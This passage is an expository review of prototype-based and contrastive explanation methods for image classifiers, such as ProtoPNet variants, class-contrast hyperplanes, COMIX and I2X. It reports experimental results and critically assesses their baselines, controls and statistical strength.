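Zhu and colleagues' own network learns its prototypes by clustering image patches within each class. It excludes the background and gives each prototype about the same number of patches, which stops the prototypes from all settling on the wing. With the same encoder and the 200 bird species, the networks had these distinctiveness scores, in per cent:

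| Network | Three prototypes per class | Five prototypes per class |
|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 5.8 | 12.0 |
| TesNet | 41.2 | 81.9 |
| ProtoPool | 87.6 | 89.6 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 86.4 | 94.5 |

The original ProtoPNet's prototypes are very repetitive with this encoder, while ProtoPool does slightly better than Zhu and colleagues' network when each class has three prototypes. At a threshold of 0.6, their network scored 73.6 on comprehensiveness, TesNet 43.2 and ProtoPNet 7.5. At a threshold of 0.8, the scores fell to 32.1, 10.6 and 0.8, so a score is hard to interpret without its threshold.

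Both scores measure where prototypes fall in an image, which limits their use for describing a class. A prototype for the head of a brown hen and another for the head of a white hen may mark the same spot in every photograph. The two would get a low distinctiveness score, as if they were redundant, even though together they show how hens vary. The comprehensiveness score is based on the assumption that a good explanation covers the whole object. If a network recognizes crows by their beaks alone, an accurate explanation would cover only the beak and is likely to score badly.

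### Near and far examples of one class

*Uncertainty-Aware Explanations Through Probabilistic Self-Explainable Neural Networks* (Vadillo, Santana and colleagues, 2024) presents Prob-PSENN, an extension of Li and colleagues' digit network. It replaces that network's fixed prototypes with a probability distribution for each class, from which it can draw as many prototypes as needed rather than a set number.

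Each distribution is a bell-shaped cloud in the latent space. To classify an image, Prob-PSENN draws one prototype per class and uses the negative squared distance to each as that class's logit. It repeats this many times and averages the resulting probabilities. A decoder turns the prototypes into pictures, which have three uses:

- The nearest prototypes of the predicted class justify the prediction.
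- The farthest prototypes of that class show other valid forms it can take.
- The nearest prototypes of other classes are counterarguments.

For a handwritten 4 that could also be a 9, the display can show similar 4s, a very different 4, and some 9s that look much like the image. This combines a within-class and a between-class explanation.

A prototype far from the input isn't necessarily unusual for its class. If the input is an oddly written 4, the farthest prototypes may be ordinary 4s. The display also doesn't show how common each form is. Because each class has a single cloud, a class with two separate forms could get prototypes halfway between them that resemble neither, although training pushes the encoder to arrange each class to fit its cloud.

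This flexibility did not reduce accuracy much. Prob-PSENN reached 99.4% on handwritten digits and 92.0% on small pictures of clothing. An otherwise identical version with fixed prototypes was within 0.2 percentage points of these results on average.

Prob-PSENN can also flag outliers by comparing an image's average distance to the prototypes of the nearest class with the distances of that class's training images. Vadillo and colleagues flagged images that were farther away than 99% of the training images. When they ran the older digit network on the same images, it misclassified 24% of the flagged digits but only 0.5% of the others.

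The threshold flagged 3% of the test digits and 9% of the clothing. If test images were as close to the prototypes as training images are, it would flag about 1%. Setting the threshold with images that the network did not train on would be better. Vadillo and colleagues also found it hard to learn these distributions in spaces with many dimensions and tested the method only on small, simple images.

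### Checking against labels the network never saw

It's hard to tell whether prototypes capture real subgroups, because there is usually no list of the right ones. Kim and Ha (2026), in *Engram Memory Network*, test this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 broad groups of five, such as trees, which include pines and oaks. They train each network on the broad labels only, then use the finer labels to check whether the prototype it shows for a pine is also a pine.

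Their network stores 2,000 training images as prototypes. It repeatedly mixes the encoded input with the stored images that resemble it most, and after 24 rounds it shows the three with the highest activation. The top prototype came from the right hidden subclass at these rates:

| Network | Top prototype in the right subclass |
|---|---|
| Engram Memory Network | 39.9% |
| ProtoPFormer | 19.5% |
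| ProtoViT | 15.9% |
| ProtoPNet | 2.3% |

The networks learned the broad groups, so a fairer baseline is a random image from the right group, which would match the subclass 20% of the time. Kim and Ha instead give the chance level as 1%, since there are 100 subclasses. Against the 20% baseline, ProtoPFormer does no better than chance, and ProtoPNet's top prototype probably often comes from the wrong group. The Engram Memory Network does about twice as well as a random choice within the group, which is good evidence that it finds some structure within the labelled groups, though its top prototype is still from the wrong subclass 60% of the time.

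The source of that structure is less clear. The encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, whose narrow classes include many of the same animals and objects. Kim and Ha also attribute the network's good prototypes partly to the requirement that it reconstruct the input, but removing reconstruction from the training objective did not noticeably change how similar the prototypes looked on CIFAR-10.

The test is still worth copying. Anyone with detailed labels, such as subtypes of a disease, can withhold them during training and then use them to check whether the prototypes match the input's subtype. The test does not show whether the network's prediction depends on that subtype.

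### What a subgroup can mean

PCX finds groups of predictions with similar reasons, but a person has to decide what each group means. Dreyer and colleagues found four kinds in ImageNet:

| Meaning | Examples | What an inspector would see |
|---|---|---|
| Real variety | Brown, white and black hens | The label is right, and the evidence is part of the object |
| Wrong labels | Tigers labelled "tiger cat", buses labelled "passenger car" (a railway carriage) | The object belongs to another class |
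| Spurious cue | White wolves behind fences, cats in cartons | The label is right, but important evidence lies outside the object |
| Poor data | Blurry milk cans, spiked helmets cropped out of the picture | The object is unclear or missing |

The first step in telling these apart is to check the labels of the images nearest the prototype. This needs someone who knows the classes, because a Leopard Lacewing, for example, is a butterfly and does not belong with the insects called lacewings. If the labels are right, the next step is to see which concepts the group uses more than the rest of the class does, and where they appear in the images.

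Some groups remain ambiguous. Dreyer and colleagues present polar bears on ice and in water as real variety, and the bears do live in both places, but the network may be using the ice as evidence for the bear. One can test this by finding images that contain only one of the two, such as a bear on grass or ice without a bear, and checking how the logit changes.

In medicine, the judgment takes more expertise. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) discusses plasters in photographs of skin lesions. The plasters appear mostly beside benign lesions, so a network may treat a plaster as a sign that a lesion is harmless. Other cues, such as marks that dermatologists draw on the skin, have a medical meaning but no causal effect on the diagnosis. The paper recommends that model developers and medical experts examine suspicious groups together.

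Once people suspect that a cue is spurious, Pahde and colleagues' procedure helps them find the other images that contain it. The procedure takes a few images with the cue and a few without, and finds the direction in the latent space that corresponds to the cue. It then ranks all other images by how far they lie in that direction. People check the top of the list and correct the labels, and the procedure recalculates the direction. Developers can use the resulting labels to retrain or correct the network and test it again. Ranking by relevance instead of activation makes the search specific to a class. This matters for cues such as cat features, which are spurious for "carton" but valid for "tabby".

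A group within a class can also be real but too rare in the training data. In *Unpacking "Baby"*, Santos, dos Santos and Murai (2025) clustered the test images of each class and combined four images from two clusters into a mosaic. They measured how much of the Grad-CAM map fell on each cluster's images. In CIFAR-100's "baby" class, more of the map fell on babies seen from the front than on babies seen from the side.

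Across classes, the clusters that attracted least tended to have few similar images in the training set, though the clusters that attracted most were not always the most common. When a cluster attracts little, it is therefore worth counting the training images of that kind. If side views of babies are scarce, collecting more of them would address the problem, while removing them as outliers would make it worse.

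## Showing what separates two classes

Grouping predictions by their reasons shows how a classifier reaches one label. Showing what separates that label from another requires choosing a second label for comparison. This is usually the class with the second-highest score, the class that the network most often confuses with the predicted one, or the class that the user expected.

When a prediction is wrong, the correct class is the natural one to compare with the predicted class. *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) presents a method that changes a misclassified image until the network predicts the correct class, which helps find the small features behind the mistake.

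### How the rival changes the answer

Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026), in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, compare the label "beagle" with two other dog labels, "English foxhound" and "Rhodesian ridgeback". They extract ten recurring concepts from the latent vectors of beagle images and divide the margin among them. Their ResNet-50 confuses beagles with foxhounds more than with ridgebacks.

When "beagle" is compared with "foxhound", several important concepts strongly raise both logits, so their effects partly cancel. One of the ten concepts clearly favours "foxhound", although it comes from beagle images. Another is among the most important for "beagle" overall but matters much less in this comparison. When "beagle" is compared with "ridgeback", more of the concepts support "beagle", and several of them barely raise the "ridgeback" logit.

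Comparing the predicted class with one that is easy to rule out can therefore produce a longer and more convincing list of reasons for the same prediction. An auditor who compares "beagle" only with "ridgeback" may find the reasons strong even if the network nearly chose "foxhound". The class the network ranked second is worth checking too, whichever rival the user asks about.

Visser and colleagues tested their rankings on 202 pairs of ImageNet classes. Deleting the two highest-ranked concepts changed the margin more than deleting two random ones. They caution that ten concepts reconstruct the latent vectors imperfectly, so the order and sign of the contributions are more reliable than their size.

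Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, tested how much the patch that best separates a bird photograph from a rival species depends on the rival. They found the patch whose replacement with a patch from a photograph of the rival most raised the rival's score. The chosen patch stayed the same 78% of the time when they used a different photograph of the same rival species, but only 42% of the time when they changed the species. Random choices among the 49 patches would match only about 2% of the time, so some parts of a bird help distinguish it from many rivals.

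Averaging over all the other classes doesn't remove the need to choose which class to compare against. In Eriksson and colleagues' maps for 200 bird species, subtracting the mean of the other classes changed almost nothing, because each class had such a small weight in the mean. Subtracting only the strongest rival class made a clear difference to the maps. For the top two classes, this gives two maps that are exact inverses, so one is enough.

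The class the user expects is harder to find. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a paper on software agents that act on beliefs, desires and intentions, suggests letting the user name it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, a separate model predicts the answer an average person would give, and that answer becomes the rival. In an experiment on recommending exercises, people learned about as much this way as when they gave their own answer first, and they felt more competent. They also learned more than with a random rival, but that difference was only marginally significant.

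Some methods called contrastive don't use a particular rival class. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest sets of concepts whose removal from the latent vector changes the prediction. For some images of ships, erasing "bay" and "countryside" together was enough. This shows what the label "ship" depends on, but the new label can be any class, as with other counterfactuals.

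### Drawing a boundary between two classes

Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025), in *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, look for what separates two whole classes in an existing network. To find what favours class A over class B, they take these steps:

1. For each class, collect up to 60 images that the network assigns to it, whether or not the label is right. Record the latent vectors at one hidden layer, where each vector belongs to a position in the image.
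2. Calculate each position's attribution, meaning how much it contributes to the logit of the image's predicted class. Discard positions with less than a quarter of the highest attribution in that image.
3. Train a linear classifier to distinguish the remaining vectors of A from those of B. For a vector x it computes z = w · x + b, which should be positive for A and negative for B. The vectors with z = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat boundary through the latent space.
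4. Go back to all positions in A's images and replace each vector x with max(z, 0) × x. This sets vectors on B's side to zero and gives more weight to those far inside A's side.
5. Factor the result into six concepts with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates every vector as a sum of non-negative amounts of six fixed patterns.
6. Illustrate each pattern with the image crops whose latent vectors point most nearly in the same direction. The crops can come from images of any class.

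The six concepts serve as prototypes. For a within-class explanation, Herdt and Otero Baguer weight the vectors by their attribution instead of using the linear classifier.

A made-up example shows what step 4 does. Suppose that each latent vector has two numbers, one for fur and one for grass, that A's images often show grass, and that training gives w = (0, 1) and b = −1:

| Position | Vector (fur, grass) | z | Vector after step 4 |
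|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (3, 0) | −1 | (0, 0) |
| Grass | (0, 4) | 3 | (0, 12) |
| Paw on grass | (3, 2) | 1 | (3, 2) |

The crop of the paw still shows fur, although the boundary between the two classes depends only on grass. A crop in the final explanation can therefore show features that both classes share, so the reader has to compare several crops to see which feature matters.

A bigger problem is that the linear classifier isn't part of the network, so it may learn differences between the two sets of latent vectors that the network doesn't use. Step 2 reduces this risk by keeping only positions that support their own class. But it measures support for one class at a time, so positions that support both classes equally are kept too.

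### Malamutes, huskies and the people beside them

Herdt and Otero Baguer contrasted Alaskan malamutes with Siberian huskies, using a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are tiny pixel changes designed to fool a network. The within-class explanations for the two breeds were nearly indistinguishable. Both mostly showed noses, eyes, ears and fur, so they didn't explain why the network would choose one breed over the other.

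To check an explanation, Herdt and Otero Baguer stack the best crop for each of the six concepts into a single image and run the network on it. The malamute crops scored only 0.14 for "malamute", compared with 0.16 for "husky" and 0.37 for "Eskimo dog". They seem to show a generic dog of this type. With this network and layer, the stacked crops received the intended label for only 22% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

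The crops for "malamute rather than husky" scored 0.50 for "malamute". Only one of the six concepts still showed a dog's head. Of the others, one showed a dog's feet on grass, one showed only grass, and one showed what looked like the tops of human heads. On the husky side, most concepts still showed parts of the head, and one showed larger eyes.

Neither grass nor a person changes a dog's breed, so these crops suggest that the network has learned something about where people photograph malamutes. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the human cue by pasting a person into the lower right corner of 60 images that the network had labelled "husky". As a control, they pasted a black patch in the same place. These are the average scores:

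| | Husky | Malamute | Husky's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.377 | 0.203 | 0.174 |
| With a black patch | 0.342 | 0.189 | 0.153 |
| With a person | 0.265 | 0.265 | 0 |

Covering part of the image accounts for little of the change, because the black patch barely reduced the "husky" class's lead over "malamute", while pasting in the person eliminated it. However, the person came from an image that the network had labelled "malamute", so the pasted patch may have contained other evidence for that breed, such as a bit of background.

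Two more controls would help to settle whether the human cue is real. One is to paste in people from husky photographs, and the other is to paste in patches without people from malamute photographs. If only the first raises the malamute score, the classifier is responding to people. The current test makes the human cue plausible but does not test the grass.

Even with this gap, the case is a good argument for between-class explanations, because an auditor who saw only the noses and ears would have had no reason to paste a person into an image.

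### Two skin tumours

Herdt and Otero Baguer also contrasted basal cell carcinoma, a skin cancer, with trichoblastoma, a tumour that looks much like it. The network in this example marks tumours in stained tissue samples and has 37 classes. The within-class explanations again looked alike, as both included the orderly rows of cells at a tumour's edge, facing in various directions.

The contrast in favour of carcinoma highlighted the epidermis, the outer layer of the skin, and white areas inside the tumour. Both cues make medical sense, whereas the cue the method found for malamutes was suspicious. A carcinoma is sometimes attached to the epidermis, while a trichoblastoma never is, and white gaps often separate a carcinoma from the surrounding tissue.

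Herdt and Otero Baguer tested the boundary by masking the 20% of pixels that lay farthest on the trichoblastoma side in images of that tumour. The carcinoma score rose from 0.013 to 0.408, and the trichoblastoma score fell from 0.889 to 0.467. Masking more or fewer pixels had less effect on the carcinoma score. The test failed in the other direction, because masking the strongest carcinoma evidence in carcinoma images lowered both scores.

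A likely reason is that masking can only remove evidence, so it changes the predicted class only if the image already contains enough evidence for the other class. The trichoblastoma images apparently contained features that the network also uses as evidence of carcinoma, while the carcinoma images had too little that it uses as evidence of trichoblastoma. A failed masking test therefore doesn't show that the boundary is wrong.

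The example also shows a weakness of image crops. Herdt and Otero Baguer used a generative network to create pictures that match each concept, and for carcinoma, some of these showed a tumour edge facing in one particular direction. The matching crops from real samples just showed islands of tumour, so someone who saw only the crops would not have guessed that the direction of the edge mattered.

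### Pushing images across the boundary

Another test adds evidence instead of removing it, by shifting the latent vectors of class B images towards A, at right angles to the boundary. If the boundary captures a difference the network uses, the prediction should change to A.

This worked in both directions for the skin tumours, with the target's score reaching 0.721 for carcinoma and 0.673 for trichoblastoma. Across many pairs of classes, the results were mixed:

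| Network | Prediction changed to A | Test failed |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | 79.5% | 20.5% |
| Tissue network | 69.4% | 30.6% |
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 34.3% | 65.7% |
| ResNet-34, ordinary training | 29.1% | 70.9% |

With ordinary training, the test failed for about two-thirds of the pairs, even though Herdt and Otero Baguer used the best of ten shift distances and required an average score of only 0.1 for the new class. Raising the minimum to 0.5 lowered the adversarially trained network's success rate from 79.5% to 60.4%.

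For the three ImageNet networks, the pairs were random, so most of them joined very different classes. These rates are therefore little evidence of how well the method works on similar classes, where people are most likely to want it. It makes sense to test the pair in question before showing anyone the crops, and to discard the explanation if the pair fails. Herdt and Otero Baguer give similar advice about classes whose stacked crops fail. They tested the method only on convolutional networks, and the user has to choose the hidden layer.

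### Swapping in parts of a rival image

Goyal and colleagues' method explains a single prediction by replacing parts of the image with parts of a real image from another class. It represents each image as a grid of latent vectors, 7 by 7 for their bird network. It copies one cell from the second image over one cell of the first, runs the rest of the network and records the score for the other class. After trying all 49 × 49 = 2,401 combinations, it keeps the one with the highest score. It then repeats the search, without reusing cells, until the network predicts the other class.

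Changing the prediction took an average of 5.3 swaps when the rival was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. A display of only the first swap therefore shows the strongest single difference, which is usually not enough to change the prediction.

The chosen cells fell on the bird 97% of the time, so the swaps rarely relied on the background. But the cells showed the same body part in both images only 20% of the time. Readers can learn from comparing matching parts, such as two beaks, but mismatched parts mostly confuse them. In one failure, the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs. In another, it correctly chose the neck, but the birds were in different poses, so the combined picture made little sense.

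Swapping can also explain mistakes. In one photograph, the red spot on a red-winged blackbird's wing was hard to see, and the network labelled the bird a bronzed cowbird. With the correct species as the rival, the search copied in a red spot from another blackbird, which shows the user what the network had missed.

Photographs of the rival class are easy to get because any labelled collection contains them. *Making Heads or Tails* (2022) cites this as an advantage of swapping over methods that need detailed annotations. Its method uses several rival images at once, which should make it easier to find a matching part in a similar pose. *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) criticizes earlier methods for searching every cell in the grid, including those unlikely to matter.

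### Moving an input towards a rival's prototype

Another approach is to change the input until the prediction changes. A simple search for the smallest such change often finds one that looks like noise. *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes* (Van Looveren and Klaise, 2019) prevents this by pulling the changed input towards a prototype of another class.

If x is the input and δ is the change, the search minimizes

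c × (prediction loss) + β × ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + θ × ‖E(x + δ) − p‖²

The first term rewards a change of prediction. The next two keep the change to the input small and limited to a few features. In the last term, E is an encoder and p is the prototype of the rival class. The prototype is the average latent vector of that class's examples nearest to the input (five for handwritten digits). An example's class is the one the classifier predicts, not its true label.

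Their example for tabular data is a house that a model values at less than £500,000. Adding bedrooms may be enough to push the valuation above that, but the result has far too many bedrooms for its floor area to resemble real houses in the higher price range. Using a prototype of those houses would increase the floor area too. This makes the result more realistic, but the explanation is longer because more features change.

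For handwritten digits, the prototype term cut the average search time from 13.1 to 3.1 seconds. To measure how well a changed digit fits its new class, Van Looveren and Klaise trained an autoencoder (a network that compresses and reconstructs its input) for each class. They divided the new class's reconstruction error by the old class's, so a value below 1 means that the digit fits its new class better. The prototype term lowered the average from 1.56 to 1.16. Because this is still above 1, many of the changed digits probably still fit their old class slightly better. On measurements of breast tumours, the ratio fell from 2.07 to 0.94.

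The prototype can also replace the prediction loss, which helps when the user can run the classifier but not look inside it. Estimating the gradient of the prediction loss for a 28 by 28 image takes 1,568 runs of the classifier at every step, while a search guided only by the prototype needs one run per step to check whether the prediction has changed.

By default, the rival is the class with the nearest prototype in the latent space, which may be neither the runner-up nor the class the user had in mind. A question about a particular rival requires that class's prototype instead. The search also stops when the prediction changes to any other class, so it's important to check that the new label is the intended one.

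Without an encoder, the method uses one of the nearest real examples from the rival class and measures distance between the raw features. This is reasonable for a table of measurements but not for photographs. *Making Heads or Tails* also notes that the difficulty of creating realistic images has limited many generative methods to small problems.

### Letting training images vote

COMIX (Sivaprasad, Kangin and colleagues, 2025) compares an image with training images one feature at a time. It needs a B-cos network, whose layers give a large output only when their input points in nearly the same direction as their weights. For a given image, such a network reduces to a single matrix multiplication, so the user can see exactly how much each pixel contributed to a feature.

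COMIX first finds the training image most similar to the user's image and takes its class as a provisional label. It selects the features most informative about that class, then finds the training images with the closest value for each feature. Each of these images counts as a vote for its class, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. The explanation shows the matching regions in the user's image and in the training images.

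In one example, COMIX labels a photograph "Bombay cat". Seven of the matching images show Bombay cats and one shows a boxer dog. The seven cats give the within-class explanation, and the boxer shows which feature points to another class. The user doesn't choose which other class appears, and none appears if all the matching images vote for the same class.

COMIX chooses its features for the provisional class, so the votes may leave out a feature that matters only for a rival class, such as boxers. Sivaprasad and colleagues acknowledge the reliance on provisional labels as a limitation. They also prove that the explanation is sufficient for the prediction, but the proof assumes that every vote agrees with the provisional label, so it doesn't cover the Bombay cat or any other case with a dissenting vote.

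Matching by the closest value can also mislead, because an image that barely activates a feature may be matched with others that barely activate it. The highlighted regions then show something that both images mostly lack. Displaying the feature's value beside each match would show when this happens.

On birds, COMIX reached 74.1% accuracy, compared with 79.2% for a B-cos network without the voting. On ImageNet, the figures were 74.3% and 77.8%, and on cars, COMIX was slightly ahead. COMIX is less accurate on some collections, but it shows the user the images that decided the prediction. The method works the same way with any labelled set, so a hospital could replace the training images with cases that its doctors trust.

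### Comparing an image with its nearest rival

*Toward Simple and Robust Contrastive Explanations for Image Classification* (Kaidashova, Finzel and Schmid, 2025) combines a similar real image with a list of differences. For a photograph of a teapot, the method finds the vase with the most similar latent vector. It calculates how relevant each of the network's 512 concepts is to each prediction, lists the relevant concepts for each, and removes those that appear in both lists. If someone has named the concepts, the explanation takes the form "teapot rather than vase, because the image contains a spout and lacks a narrow neck".

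This answers the question that Miller found neglected, why two images got different labels, but it doesn't calculate the margin for the teapot photograph. Relevance to "teapot" in one image and relevance to "vase" in another are measured separately, each within its own class. A concept that appears in both lists is left out, even if it matters much more to one prediction.

To keep the lists short, Kaidashova and colleagues sort the concepts by relevance and divide them into four ranges that each account for a quarter of the total. The median explanation had about 17 concepts in the strongest range and about 100 in the weakest. They conclude that more relevant concepts lead to simpler explanations, but much of this follows from how they defined the ranges. For example, it takes only five concepts to make up a quarter of the total if each contributes 5%, but 100 if each contributes 0.25%.

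They also tested whether the lists stay the same length when the image changes slightly. Turning it upside down made little difference, but turning it by 10 degrees changed the length in several ranges. The paper's results section reports that added noise made explanations shorter, but its discussion contradicts this and reports longer ones. Length is a weak test because two lists of 17 concepts may have none in common.

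The network was a VGG-16 retrained to recognize only teapots and vases. An explanation of this two-class network may not apply to the original 1,000-class network, so it's better to explain an existing classifier without retraining it.

The best choice among these methods depends on the question and on what the user can do with the network:

| The user's question | Method to prefer | What it needs |
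|---|---|---|
| What separates these two classes in general? | Hyperplane contrast | Access to a hidden layer, images of both classes, and a shift test that succeeds for this pair |
| Which evidence favours this class over a named rival? | Dividing the margin among prototypes or concepts | A prototype network, or concepts extracted from an existing one |
| Which part of this image would have to look different? | Region swapping | Access to a hidden layer, and rival images in a similar pose |
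| Which values would have to change? | Prototype-guided counterfactual | A table of measurements or simple images; access to predictions is enough |
| Which known cases decided the prediction? | COMIX | A B-cos network, and often some loss of accuracy |
| How does this image differ from a similar one with another label? | Nearest rival image with concept relevance | Access to a hidden layer, and someone to name the concepts |

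## Following both kinds of explanation through training

Examining a finished network can show which evidence it uses, but not when it began to use it. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps, and developers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, during training. Comparing checkpoints can show when a prototype began to support a class and when it began to separate that class from a rival class.

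I2X, short for "Interpretability to Explainability", is a 2026 method that makes this comparison for ordinary image classifiers. Papernotes' *Why Does It Look There?*, a summary of the paper that introduced I2X, describes these steps:

1. Run training images through the finished network and record the latent vector of every patch. Compress the vectors and sort them into K clusters with k-means. The cluster centres are the prototypes. I2X's developers used 32 for handwritten digits and 128 for the photographs of CIFAR-10.
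2. Assign each patch j to its nearest prototype, aⱼ.
3. At each checkpoint t, make a Grad-CAM map of every image and average it over each prototype's patches. The result is the prototype's intensity: Pₖᵗ = (sum of the map's values where aⱼ = k) / (number of patches where aⱼ = k).
4. Calculate how the network's confidence in each class changed between one checkpoint and the next, and group the images whose confidence changed in similar ways. I2X does this with HDBSCAN, a clustering method that doesn't need the number of groups in advance.
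5. Relate the changes in intensity to the changes in confidence by ridge regression: βᵗ = (πᵀπ + λI)⁻¹ πᵀC.

In the last formula, π holds the changes in prototype intensity, C holds the changes in confidence, and I is the identity matrix. Each number in β estimates how much confidence rises when one prototype's intensity rises by 1 and the others stay the same. The penalty λ keeps these estimates from becoming very large when the intensities tend to change together.

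Here is a made-up image of a 7 with four patches:

| Patch | Prototype | Grad-CAM value | Value at the next checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top stroke, left | Stroke | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Top stroke, middle | Stroke | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Corner | Corner | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Background | Background | 0 | 0 |

The stroke's intensity falls from 0.6 to 0.3, and the corner's rises from 0.2 to 0.9. If the network also became more confident in 7 on this image and similar ones, the regression will probably give the corner a positive number for 7.

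Within a class, I2X divides prototypes into shared ones, which appear in all members, and specialised ones, which appear in only some. The horizontal and diagonal strokes of a 7 are shared, while a short bar through the stem would be specialised. In ProtoPool, "shared" prototypes are instead those that several classes use.

The between-class view comes from the changes in confidence. If confidence is a softmax probability, any gain for 7 must come from other digits, and I2X shows which digit lost confidence. But probabilities hide changes late in training. With only two classes, raising the margin from 5 to 10 moves the probability from 0.993 to 0.99995, so evidence that doubled the margin would have almost no effect on the regression. Using the margin instead of the probability in step 5 would avoid this.

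### What happened to the sevens

I2X was applied to a ResNet-50 learning handwritten digits. The network learned early to separate 7 from digits with clearly different prototypes, such as 2 and 6. It learned later to separate 7 from 1 and 9, which share several prototypes with 7. A prototype that helped separate 7 from 9 emerged at checkpoint T31, and one that helped separate 7 from 1 emerged only at T43.

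The prototype that helped with 1 was P-20, the corner at the right of a 7. The I2X paper describes it as reliable evidence for 7 over 2 but uncertain evidence for 7 over 1, so a prototype's reliability depends on the rival class.

Another prototype, P-26, switched between supporting 7 and supporting 2 during training. It moved to 2 when the network began to use a different prototype, P-19, as evidence for 7. Plausibly, P-26 represented something both digits contain, and the network could stop counting it towards 7 once it had better evidence. An explanation of the finished network would show P-26 as evidence for 2, but would not show that it had earlier supported 7.

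I2X describes early checkpoints using prototypes from the finished network, and each patch keeps its prototype throughout training. If the corner's intensity rises early in training, this shows that Grad-CAM highlighted a patch that the finished network treats as a corner, but the early network may have detected only a dark edge there.

*Concept Evolution in Deep Learning Training* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by describing each neuron anew at every checkpoint, using the ten images that activate it most. One neuron that became important for recognizing goldfinches first responded to dark backgrounds, then to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. Labeling it only from the finished network would have made it look like a head detector from the start. Clustering the features again at each checkpoint would show whether I2X's digit prototypes change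 in a similar way.

### Another order, other prototypes

I2X's developers then retrained the network from scratch with the images in a different order. It began to separate 7 from 2 using P-16, a dot near the top centre, instead of the corner. While a new uncertain prototype, P-17, alternated between the two digits, no other prototype supported 7. The second network mistook more 7s for 2s than the first did.

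Other experiments make it plausible that retraining changes the evidence a network uses. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) trained several kinds of classifier on handwritten digits, changing only the order of the images between runs. Each explanation gave every pixel an importance score, and a simple program was trained to guess which of two models had produced it. Consistency is 1 if the program does no better than chance and 0 if it is always right. A ResNet-18 scored 0 and a small convolutional network 0.05, although accuracy barely varied. A support vector machine scored 0.96.

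Two networks with a consistency score of 0 may still rely on mostly the same strokes, because the program receives hundreds of pixel scores at once and can detect a slight but regular difference that no person would notice. However, *Agree to Disagree* includes chest X-rays where the differences fell on the lungs and heart as well as on the background. *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) also reports considerable differences between the maps of two independently trained InceptionV3 networks.

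The order of the training images can affect how well a network handles new kinds of images, as well as how its decisions are explained. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes networks that learned to judge whether two shapes are the same. They all started from identical pretrained weights, and only the batches of training images differed. With one type of network, three of five runs worked well on new kinds of shapes, while the other two did much worse.

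It is less clear that the order itself is the cause. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 small networks on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, varying only that source. Pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6% of test images when only the order differed, and on 10.7% when only the initial weights differed. Changing a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent had roughly the same effect. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) likewise finds, in similar experiments, that any one random factor can produce the full variation between runs. But in runs of only four epochs (passes through the training data), fixing the order and the random alterations to the images reduced the variance in accuracy by 26%.

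So the new order may have changed the course of training just as any other disturbance would. With one run per order, I2X cannot separate the effect of the order from chance. A better experiment would train several networks on each of several orders, with a tiny change to one initial weight each time. If the order matters, networks trained on the same order should use more similar prototypes than networks trained on different orders.

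The clustering also needs checking, because k-means can give different clusters from different starting points. If each run had its own clustering, some of the contrast between P-20 and P-16 could come from the clustering. If both runs used the first network's clusters, those may describe the second network badly. Repeating the clustering several times on one network would show how much the results vary because of the clustering alone.

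The order in which the network learns to separate digits may vary less between training runs than the prototypes it uses to separate them. *Let's Agree to Agree* (Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall, 2019) found that networks learn the images of common benchmarks in a similar order, and that the similarity is strongest between networks with the same architecture. Most runs may well separate 7 from 2 before they separate 7 from 1, even if they rely on different strokes.

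### Leaving out the uncertain prototype

If P-17 confuses the network, training on images without it might reduce the confusion. I2X's developers tested this by fine-tuning the second network, which means training it a little further. The full set for fine-tuning was 10% of the training data, and the curated set left out every image that contained P-17. They repeated each experiment five times. The table gives averages, with standard deviations for the confusions where ± appears:

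| Images used for fine-tuning | Confusions of 2 and 7 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full set, one epoch | 14.8 | 98.52% |
| Curated set, one epoch | 9.8 ± 2.9 | 98.67% |
| Full set, two epochs | 9.6 ± 2.9 | 98.46% |
| Curated set, two epochs | 9.0 ± 4.9 | 98.31% |
| Curated set, then full set | 8.4 ± 1.9 | 98.64% |

After one epoch, training on the curated set produced five fewer confusions than training on the full set. A second epoch on the full set reduced its count to 9.6, so training longer helped about as much as leaving images out. After two epochs, the best strategy produced 1.2 fewer confusions than the full set. The standard error of that difference is about 1.5, so it could easily be chance.

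Similar I2X tests on two other networks compared two epochs on the full set with one epoch on a curated set followed by one on the full set. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the uncertain prototype was P-72, an edge between black and orange that appears on both cats and dogs. Leaving out the cats and dogs with this edge reduced confusions between the two classes from 261 to 239 (standard deviations 31 and 22). If these averages also come from five runs each, the standard error of the difference is about 17, so the drop is weak evidence. For an InceptionV3 on handwritten digits, the prototype was the upper-right arc of a 9, which some 4s also have. Confusions of 4 and 9 fell from 12.6 to 10.8, while accuracy stayed at 99.1%.

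All three changes are in the hoped-for direction, which is mildly encouraging. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.0%, which is about 259 more correct answers on 10,000 test images. But only 23 of these can come from fewer confusions between cats and dogs, so most of the gain must come from errors that P-72 was not supposed to explain. Either removing images helped for some other reason, or much of the gain is noise (the standard deviations of the two accuracies are 2.8 and 2.7 points).

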